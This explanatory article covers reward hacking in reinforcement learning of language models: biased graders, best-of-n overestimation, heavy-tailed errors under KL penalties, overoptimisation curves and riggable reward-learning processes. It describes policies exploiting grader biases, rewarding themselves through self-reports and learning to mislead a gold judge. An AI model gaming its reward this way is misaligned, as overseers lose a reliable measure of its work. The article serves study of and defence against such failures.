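# Training rewards built from estimates that the trained system can influence

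## Training rewards that are estimates

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by scoring what they produce. The system answers a question or carries out a task, a scoring procedure assigns the output a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. Developers apply this method to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, after the models have learned to write from large collections of text. For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by comparing the output with a known answer. Essays, medical explanations and summaries have no such answer available, so developers use an estimate of how good the output is, such as another model's grade, the system's own stated confidence or a user's rating.

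Estimates contain errors, and some of those errors depend on what the system does. A system in training can therefore get a higher reward by doing better work or by raising the estimate without improving the work. Its designers usually see only the reward, so they have trouble telling which has happened. Researchers call the system in training the *policy*, meaning a rule that turns inputs into outputs or actions. The number that training maximises is the *proxy reward*, and the designers want it to track *true quality*.

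### The training loop

A language-model policy assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. It writes by drawing from that distribution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Training depends on this variety. In each training step for R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes in *DeepSeek-R1*, the policy wrote 16 replies to each of 32 questions. A scoring program gave each reply a reward, and the algorithm then changed the policy's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. The run lasted 10,400 steps and produced more than five million scored replies.

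A raw reward is hard to use on its own, since a 6 may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a simple remedy, which is to compare each reply with the others that the policy wrote for the same question. The result is the *group-relative advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of reply $i$, $G$ is the number of replies in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean.

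Suppose a policy writes four summaries of the same document and a grader scores them 6, 8, 7 and 3. The mean is 6, so the scores differ from it by 0, +2, +1 and −3. The squares of these differences add up to 14. Dividing by four, as in the formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), gives 3.5, whose square root is about 1.87. Dividing each difference by 1.87 gives advantages of 0, +1.07, +0.53 and −1.60. Training makes the second and third summaries more probable and the fourth less probable, and does not push the first either way.

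When the reward comes only at the end of a reply, every token receives the same advantage, so the update cannot identify which sentence earned the score. Two terms limit the update. A clipping rule limits how much a single round can gain by changing a reply's probability, and a penalty applies to the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference policy. In the R1-Zero run, the developers replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps.

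Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between scores that are close together, which matters a good deal for estimated rewards. If four summaries score 7, 7, 7 and 7.1, the last one gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, the same as with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. When the replies are about equally good, a tenth of a point that the grader happens to add for wording can determine the whole update.

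### Checked answers and estimated ones

R1-Zero learned from rewards that a program could compute by checking its output. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a specified place, where a rule compared it with the correct answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. A second reward, for following the required format, carried equal weight. During training, the model's accuracy on a set of American competition mathematics problems from 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

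A checked reward is still a proxy, although *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) claims that with such rewards the advantage reflects "genuine task quality rather than a learned proxy". Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that code can pass every available test and still fail on inputs the tests omit, and that the expected reward is the probability that the checker accepts a reply, rightly or wrongly. They also prove that the record of training (prompts, replies, verdicts and anything derived from them) looks the same whether or not the checker is accepting errors. Unlike an essay grade, which is entirely a judgment and has no list of test cases to extend, a test suite goes wrong only where it has a gap, and an engineer can close a gap by writing another test.

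Developers would mostly prefer checkable rewards, but they use estimates because much of what people want from language models can't be checked that way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the quality of an answer to an open medical question as depending on factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning, which can't all be judged by checking a final answer. DeepSeek-AI kept neural reward models away from mathematics and code because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and it named writing as a task for which a dependable reward is difficult to build. It still used reward models for general helpfulness and safety, since the alternative was to leave those qualities out of reinforcement learning. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes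 a similar split, with checkers for logic and code and a model's judgment for tasks without a verifiable result.

### Four kinds of estimate

A *model grader* is any model whose score serves as the reward. Some developers train one for the purpose. For its helpfulness grader, DeepSeek-AI had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of replies to the same question. DeepSeek-AI ran each comparison four times with the replies in random order, averaged the results and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It then used 66,000 such pairs to train a network that gives a reply a single score. That score estimates DeepSeek-V3's preference, which is at best an estimate of what a user would find helpful. Other developers skip this training and ask a general-purpose language model to judge each reply, often against a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria that the grader checks one by one. In the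 version that Mahmoud and colleagues study, the grader marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the met criteria's share of the total weight.

A *self-report* is an estimate that comes from the policy's own output. The policy may grade its answer, state that it is 90% confident, or finish a programming task by declaring that all the tests pass, and the training procedure converts that statement directly into reward. A milder version occurs in model grading, where the policy's statement affects the reward only through the grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines judge biases including self-praise, where a reply scores higher because it praises itself.

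*Internal signals* are based on what the policy computes rather than what it claims. A policy is certain, in a statistical sense, when it puts nearly all its probability on one next token. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) measured how far the policy's next-token probabilities were from an even spread, averaged this over all the tokens of a reply, and used the resulting "self-certainty" as the only reward. *No Free Lunch* (2025) lists related signals, including the entropy of single tokens or whole replies (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) and majority voting, which rewards a reply for agreeing with the policy's most common answer. These rewards need no answer key, grader or human. But they contain no outside information about whether the answer is right, so they help only where certainty and correctness correlate. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code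 Reasoning?* (2026) tests for that link by comparing the certainty of correct and incorrect programs.

The last kind of estimate comes from *human ratings and behaviour*. A user clicks a thumbs-up, a paid annotator picks the better of two replies, or a company infers satisfaction from whether people continue the conversation or come back the next day. Scoring hundreds of replies by hand at every training step would be slow, so developers commonly collect a stock of ratings and fit a reward model to them, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The policy's grader is then a model that has learned from people, including from their mistakes. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes two familiar results of this, in which an answer scores higher for being longer or for agreeing more with the user, without being better.

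### Quality, bias and noise

Wang and colleagues write the score that a language-model judge gives as a sum of three parts, and the same split serves for the other kinds of estimate:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Noise is the part of the error that would change if the same grader scored the same reply again. It averages out over many scores, which is one reason to ask for a comparison four times. Bias is the part that depends on some feature of the reply, such as its length, its tone or a favourite word. It recurs whenever that feature does, so averaging four scores doesn't remove it.

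The scores of the four summaries in the earlier example can now be broken into parts. Suppose the document is an official report on a factory fire, and its central finding is that someone had switched off the sprinklers. The first summary is short and leads with that finding. The second has a line for each chapter and ends by saying that it covers all the main findings, but it never mentions the sprinklers. The grader gives it three points for sounding complete. The numbers are invented, and in a real training run only the columns for the score and the resulting advantage would be visible.

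| Summary | True quality | Bias | Noise | Score | Advantage from score | Advantage if true quality were the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 0 | −1 | 6 | 0.00 | +1.34 |
| Second | 5 | +3 | 0 | 8 | +1.07 | −0.45 |
| Third | 6 | 0 | +1 | 7 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1.60 | −1.34 |

If the reward were true quality, training would push the policy towards the first summary and slightly away from the second. With the grader's score as the reward, training pushes hardest towards the second. Both rewards push the policy away from the fourth summary. A biased grader usually still carries information about quality, so much of what the policy learns from it may be real improvement. But a point of bias raises the score as much as a point of quality. Which one grows faster depends on which is easier to produce, and adding a closing line that claims completeness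 is much easier than reading the report properly.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) provides a template for generating rubrics, which requires that they not give easy marks for padding, stock phrasing, stuffed keywords or a shallow mention of each element. There is some evidence for this concern, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that completeness improved while factual correctness and conciseness got worse.

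Treating a score as the sum of quality and bias is a simplification. The two can be hard to separate even in principle (a summary with a line for each chapter may really be easier to use), and no one can observe true quality directly. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the bias themselves. They use an ordinary judge's score as the stand-in for quality and add a fixed bonus whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature, so they can track the two parts separately. Outside such experiments, the nearest substitute is a *reference measure*, a stronger or independent measurement that is used only to check the reward and is not part of it.

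### Reward hacking and influence

The policy doesn't need to intend anything in this process, or to represent that a grader exists. Suppose that early in training, one summary in fifty happens to end with a line claiming full coverage. The line raises the summary's score slightly above what its content would earn, which also raises its advantage within its group. If the score is above the group's mean, the update makes all the summary's tokens more probable, including the closing line. If it is still below the mean, the update reduces their probability by less than it would have without the line. Provided these summaries are otherwise about as good as the rest, the line becomes more common over many groups, and the grader keeps scoring summaries higher for including it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants exploitable flaws in the settings where AI agents work, asks whether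 an agent that triggers one does so deliberately or is merely exploring. The answer affects what to expect of that agent elsewhere. The update is the same either way, because its formula uses the reply's score regardless of how the reply got it.

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without a matching rise in true quality. Published definitions vary in strictness. Wang and colleagues require that bias grow while true quality stays flat or falls, which would exclude a run where quality rises slightly and the score rises a lot. Moya and colleagues use a 2022 definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies, the one with the higher expected proxy reward has the lower expected true reward. This is a property of the reward before any training, so a particular run on a hackable proxy may still turn out well.

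DeepSeek-AI reported that while it trained a model on the helpfulness grader, the reward kept rising but performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The company attributed this to systematic biases in the grader, and in the final stage of training R1 it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Codeforces does not measure helpfulness, so the decline is better evidence that training had damaged the model's reasoning than that the helpfulness scores did not reflect real helpfulness. It does show that the rising reward was no guide to the model's overall performance.

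A policy can hack a reward only if it has *influence* over it, meaning a causal path from the policy's behaviour to the reward that does not run through true quality. In the fire example, the path leads from the closing line to the grader's score. A grader can also be wrong without giving the policy any influence. If it marks every summary of a legal document two points too low, the policy cannot change that by writing differently, and the error cancels out of the advantage because every reply in the group shares it. At the other extreme is a self-report, where the policy sets its own reward by writing it down.

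## Why optimising an estimate selects for its errors

When a policy produces several outputs and training selects the ones that an imperfect estimate scores highest, those scores tend to be too high. A high score can come from high quality or from an error in the output's favour, so the selected outputs tend to have more of both than the rest. This happens even if the policy has no influence over its grader.

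### The best of 100

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest case, since it leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n outputs for the same prompt, a grader scores them, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose n is 100 and each score is the sum of true quality Q and an error E, which combines the bias and noise of the previous section. Suppose also that Q and E are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the grader is right on average.

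The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winning score averages √2 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Quality and error have the same distribution and contribute equally to the score, so each accounts for half of the winning score on average, about 1.77. The winner is better than a typical output, but its average score is twice its average quality. Selecting by quality itself would give an average quality of about 2.51.

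The grader's errors average zero over all 100 outputs but are positive on average among the winners, because an output can win through high quality or a large positive error. The first reinforcement learning update applies the same kind of selection by making replies that score above the mean more probable, before the policy has learned anything about its grader. In this example, those replies have an expected quality of 0.56 and an expected error of 0.56.

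Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When quality and error are independent, normal and centred on zero, an output with score $s$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid Q+E=s] = s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

Selection therefore divides its effect between quality and error in proportion to their variances. For the best of 100 outputs, with the variance of quality fixed at 1, the rule gives these averages:

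| Variance of the error | Winning score | Quality of the winner | Error of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 9 | 7.93 | 0.79 | 7.14 |

As the grader gets less accurate, the winner's score rises but its actual quality falls. Designers who compared these graders by their winners' scores would therefore choose the least accurate one.

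Drawing more outputs still improves the winner. With 10,000 outputs instead of 100 and an error variance of 1, the winning score averages 5.45 and the winner's quality averages 2.72. The quality and the overestimate have grown by the same amount. If all errors were like this, more optimisation would always improve the output, but by less than the increase in score.

### Errors with heavy tails

That conclusion depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Under a normal distribution, an error above 20 is more than 10¹⁶ times less likely than one above 18. A score of 20 is therefore most likely to come from a quality of 10 and an error of 10, because reaching it through either one alone would require a far more extreme value.

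A *heavy-tailed* distribution has a tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{tx}\Pr(E>x)$ goes to infinity with $x$ for every $t>0$. For example, under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, an error above 20 is about 73% as likely as one above 18. If quality is still normal, only about 2% of outputs have a quality above 2. An output that scores 20 therefore almost certainly does so through error alone, and its quality is probably little better than that of an output picked at random.

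*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) formalises this as a theorem about keeping every output whose score exceeds a threshold. The theorem assumes that quality and error are independent, that the error's distribution meets a slightly stricter version of the heavy-tail condition, and that quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold rises, the expected quality of the outputs above it approaches the average quality of all outputs, so the gain from selection shrinks to zero. If the error is still independent of quality but has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality above the threshold instead grows without bound.

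Heavy tails also make the highest score climb faster as the number of draws grows. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies distributions whose tails shrink like $\exp(-x^\theta)$, where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The expected maximum of n draws grows at most as fast as $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 doubles log n, which multiplies this bound by about 1.4 for tails like those of the normal distribution (θ = 2) and by 4 when θ is one half. A score that keeps improving rapidly as n grows is therefore a reason for suspicion.

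### What a KL penalty can guarantee

With a KL penalty that holds the policy near its starting point, training on a learned reward maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $U$ is the proxy reward, $\pi$ the policy in training, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $y$ an output and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. A reward model is usually most accurate on outputs like those it learned from, so a policy that stays close to the start should run into fewer of its large errors.

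KL divergence has a weakness because it is an average, weighting each log-ratio by how often the new policy produces the output. A policy can therefore make an extremely rare output millions of times more common with little increase in KL divergence, as long as the output remains uncommon. If the output's reward is large enough, the average reward still rises a lot.

Kwa and colleagues construct such a policy. They choose a high threshold $t$, raise the total probability of outputs that score above it to $c/t$, and scale down the rest. Each of these outputs scores more than $t$, so together they add roughly $c$ or more to the average reward. The new policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is at most about $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\Pr(U>t)}$, where $U$ is the reward of an output drawn from the starting policy. For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so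 the divergence goes to zero as $t$ rises.

Suppose the reward exceeds a large value $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, and let $c$ be 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the starting policy produces an output above the threshold once in a billion attempts, and the new policy does so once in a hundred. The average reward rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. With a threshold of 100,000, the new policy needs to exceed the threshold only once in 10,000 attempts for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.002. If the rewards followed a standard normal distribution instead, the threshold of 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

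Under the theorem, if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy and has a finite mean, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. The proof also assumes that the chosen tokens determine the output and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions fit the usual training of language models. The proof does not assume that error is independent of quality. If true quality is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence permits only a tiny gain in quality, so the proxy reward can be arbitrarily high while quality is no better than at the start.

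This proves that bad policies exist within the limit, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together, which could leave room for real improvement. A model with a finite context has finitely many inputs, so its rewards have a maximum. They can be heavy-tailed only in the practical sense that they follow a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters. A bounded reward rules the problem out, which is one argument for clipping rewards.

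Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of these, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Since random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, the researchers then searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. Producing the best sequence from that search 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is decent evidence that heavy tails weren't a practical problem for that model, though the search covered very few of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors.

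Kwa and colleagues prove that quality grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed, provided that error and quality are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper bound. They also give a counterexample with light-tailed errors that depend on quality. Quality is standard normal, outputs with a quality between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and the rest get no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the grader looks fair. Yet the average quality is about 0.74 for outputs that score above 1 and only about 0.34 for those that score above 3, because high scores come mostly from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. The average stays bounded however high the threshold is (the paper puts its limit at 0, but a direct calculation gives 1). Real graders probably make larger errors on some kinds of output than on others, so I expect this failure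 to be more common than the heavy-tailed one in current reward models.

Other penalties respond more strongly to rare outputs than KL does. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case, keeps the expected reward finite under the heavy tails they study. In the numerical example above, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 100,000 increases Rényi divergence of order 2 from about 11.5 to 16, while KL falls. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust how strictly they select outputs based on the scores for each prompt, using penalties between KL and the closely related chi-squared divergence. They also recommend caution with heavy tails, but their scores run from 0 to 1 and "heavy" means that many outputs score near the maximum, so their results don't test the theorem of Kwa and colleagues.

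### Curves that rise and fall

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured quality that first improved and then got worse under optimisation. Independent normal errors can't explain this pattern, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. Measuring it with people would have taken a very large number of human judgments, so the experiment used the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of true quality. The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a GPT-3-type policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

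They expressed the amount of optimisation as $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, measured from the starting policy. For best-of-n they used the formula $D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-(n-1)/n$, about 3.6 nats for the best of 100, which Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, describe as an upper bound. Two curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

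Both methods start from a gold score of 0, and each has its own α and β. The α term describes the early gain and the β term the loss that eventually overtakes it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d=\exp(\alpha/\beta-1)$ for reinforcement learning. The gold score returns to 0 at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. The proxy score continues to rise past the peak, so it doesn't reveal the decline.

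Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at the origin, so it can't be right for very small changes.

One of their examples shows the effect on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", and the best of 100 was a description of a tornado. The proxy scored the sponge at 0.23 and the tornado at 0.90, while the gold model scored them at 0.48 and −0.34. The gold score recovers when the best is chosen from even more answers. Results for individual questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages.

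With larger proxy models, the gold score peaked at a larger KL divergence and reached a higher value. For reinforcement learning, α stayed the same across sizes while β fell, which produces this shift in the formula above. Training the proxy on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced the later decline, but the effect didn't follow a clean formula. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxy models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't. Policy size affected the position of the peak less than one might expect, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

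Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, a reward model may learn to reward length in general. Optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Here the error depends on the output, as in the counterexample from Kwa and colleagues. They also suggest that such dependence is why light-tailed reward models can still be overoptimised.

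In the experiment, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty therefore acted much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall with language-model judges, and penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 did not prevent it. No single KL value is safe for every method, since reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar gold score.

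### Later tests of the curves

The general shape has held up better than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) examined methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure, the 2022 reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results of these methods too. A quadratic in $d$, the 2022 formula for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the data don't favour either form.

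Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing rule for data. They model outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality and ask how much any policy could gain from $M$ pairwise comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. The answer is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For the best of 100, the KL term allows a gain of about 2.69 standard deviations, close to the 2.51 that perfect ranking achieves in the worked example. When the comparisons are the tighter limit, spending more KL can't raise the bound. Aouad and colleagues accordingly advise setting the KL budget in proportion to $\log(pM)$.

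Their experiment updates the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons ($M$). On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, the highest gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, with R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) between about 0.95 and 0.99. Plain $\log M$ fit almost as well, and slightly better in some runs with noisy labels. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ clearly does not fit the data. Adding comparisons therefore improves the score slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

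This changes the account of data more than the account of the decline. The bound levels off where the 2022 curves turn down, so it limits the best achievable result but doesn't predict how much a policy loses when it is optimised too far. Aouad and colleagues also selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and they used no human labels. Neither study can detect errors that the gold model shares with its proxies, or errors that human raters would have made.

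### Selecting errors and learning to produce them

Best-of-n sampling can only find estimation errors on outputs that the policy already produces. Its overestimate grows slowly, from 1.77 to 2.72 in the worked example as n rises from 100 to 10,000. The overestimate disappears when selection stops, because the policy's next output has an expected error of zero. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, quality keeps improving as n grows.

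Training changes which summaries the system writes, so bias can accumulate from round to round, although noise can't. In the fire example, the closing line appears in one summary in fifty and adds three undeserved points. Suppose that each round of training doubles the odds of writing it. The line then appears in 14% of summaries after three rounds, 57% after six and 95% after ten, and the average error of an unselected summary rises from 0.06 points to almost 2.9. The error grows slowly at first, then rapidly, and levels off once nearly every summary has the line. Any further increase in the average error has to come from another feature.

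The error should therefore grow differently under the two processes. With selection from a fixed policy, it should grow smoothly as selection gets stronger, but at a slowing rate. When the policy learns to produce errors, the error can change little for a long time and then jump suddenly, at a point that depends on when the policy first happens to try something the grader overrates. To distinguish the two, a developer can draw one fresh reply per prompt, without choosing among replies, and compare its score with a reference measure. A consistent overestimate that was absent at the start of training means the policy itself has changed.

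Reinforcement learning involves both processes, but the policies behind the smooth curves of 2022 had not found a strategy for manipulating the grader. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do so and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. Liu and colleagues have since observed something similar. When they trained policies against judges that reason before scoring, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The policies had learned to write text that misled the gold judge as well, so the jump appeared as an improvement on the reference measure.

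## When a policy can influence its own reward: definitions and incentives

In the experiments described so far, the grader stayed the same while the policy trained against it. But many developers revise the reward during training, for example by collecting new ratings of the policy's outputs and refitting the reward model to them. A policy can then raise its reward by behaving in ways that lead to a more generous grader, as well as by producing outputs that the grader overrates.

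Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give definitions that separate finding out what the reward should be from choosing a convenient one. They call the system that acts an *agent*. It takes $n$ actions and receives an observation after each, and the whole sequence is a history, $h_n$. A reward function $R$ gives every complete history a number. At the start, the agent doesn't know which reward function applies. A *reward-learning process*, written ρ, is a rule that assigns each candidate function a probability once the history is complete. The agent tries to maximise its expected score under whichever function it ends up with:

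$$V(\pi)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R(h_n)$$

Here π is the policy and ξ is the agent's prior, the initial probabilities it assigns to the environments it might be in. The history serves both as evidence about which reward function applies and as the behavior that function scores. An agent can therefore increase its reward either by acting well or by producing evidence for a reward function that gives it a higher score.

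A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. Formally, there must be some rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment μ, such that

$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

The agent's actions then affect how much it learns about μ, but they have no effect on what there is to learn. A process is *unriggable* under a weaker condition, which is that the expected reward function

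$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$$

comes out the same for every policy π, from any partial history $h_m$ onwards. (The average of two reward functions is the function that gives each history the average of their scores.) If the condition fails, the process is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction.

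### A child asks for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the banker reward function pays 10 and the doctor function pays 1, whichever parent the child asks. The result depends on what the child believes about the parents:

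| The child's belief | Payoff from asking the mother | Payoff from asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

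The 5.5 is the average of 10 and 1. When the parents agree, one career is already right, and either parent can reveal it. When they answer independently, they sometimes disagree, and then neither career is right until the child asks. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, asking her makes banking the right career and asking him makes medicine the right one, so no rule η can assign a reward function to that family in advance. The child chooses the reward by choosing which parent to ask, but it can't benefit from that choice until it knows which parent favours banking.

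The rule for turning answers into rewards is the same in all three rows, so whether a learning process is riggable depends on what the agent knows as well as on the procedure. A policy that can affect who rates its work moves from the second row towards the third when it learns which raters are lenient, even if the rating procedure stays the same.

### Why unriggable is not enough

An influenceable process can be harmful even if it is unriggable, as Armstrong and colleagues show with an example from chess. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it may take an action that swaps the two reward functions without swapping the sides. With or without the swap, each reward function has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent is rewarded when its side loses, and losing on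 purpose is much easier than winning. Ignoring draws, if the agent wins half its games when it tries to win and loses nearly all of them when it tries to lose, the swap raises its expected reward from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

Unriggability fixes the average reward function. It doesn't fix which reward function goes with which situation, and the agent's payoff depends on that pairing.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history. The construction may need a larger set of possible environments, but it doesn't change the probabilities of the agent's observations. An agent that maximises expected reward has the same optimal behaviour under both processes.

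For the child with independent parents, the constructed process gives a reward of 14.5 if both parents would say banker, −3.5 if both would say doctor, and 5.5 if they would disagree. If the mother says banker, the father is equally likely to say banker or doctor, so the expected reward is the average of 14.5 and 5.5, which is 10, the same as the original reward for banker. If she says doctor, the expected reward is the average of −3.5 and 5.5, which is 1.

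The theorem offers limited reassurance. Optimal behaviour carries over, so the chess agent's swap is also optimal under some uninfluenceable process, one that ties the reward to facts no designer would have chosen. A fixed grader is a simpler example of the same limitation. Nothing the policy writes changes the scoring rule, so the process is uninfluenceable, yet the grader in the fire example still overrates the closing line. A policy can therefore influence its reward, in the broader sense, even when it can't change the reward function.

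### Accepting a certain loss

Riggable processes can lead to behaviour that is worse by every candidate standard. In the example of the child who knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward for either career by 1. Asking her now yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields 1, so the child still asks her, giving up a point only to change the standard. But asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 by the banker function, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor function.

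Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss under every candidate reward function. A riggable process does not always lead to such a loss, but for every riggable process, some relabelling of the candidate functions makes the optimal policy accept one. A relabelling replaces the functions with others and preserves weighted averages between them. Riggability is therefore a flaw in the structure of the process, and the reward functions determine whether it leads to a loss.

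### Counterfactual rewards

Any reward-learning process can be made uninfluenceable by asking what it would have concluded if the agent had followed some fixed default policy $\pi_0$. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with a reward written in an envelope. If an agent has to maximise the reward that the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the reward itself, which is also the position of a policy that trains on its own grades. If it has to maximise what the envelope *would have* contained had nobody switched it on, writing a note brings it nothing, since its own note is no evidence about that. In symbols, the new rule is

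$$P(R\mid\eta_{\pi_0},\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$$

and the right-hand side doesn't contain the policy that the agent actually follows.

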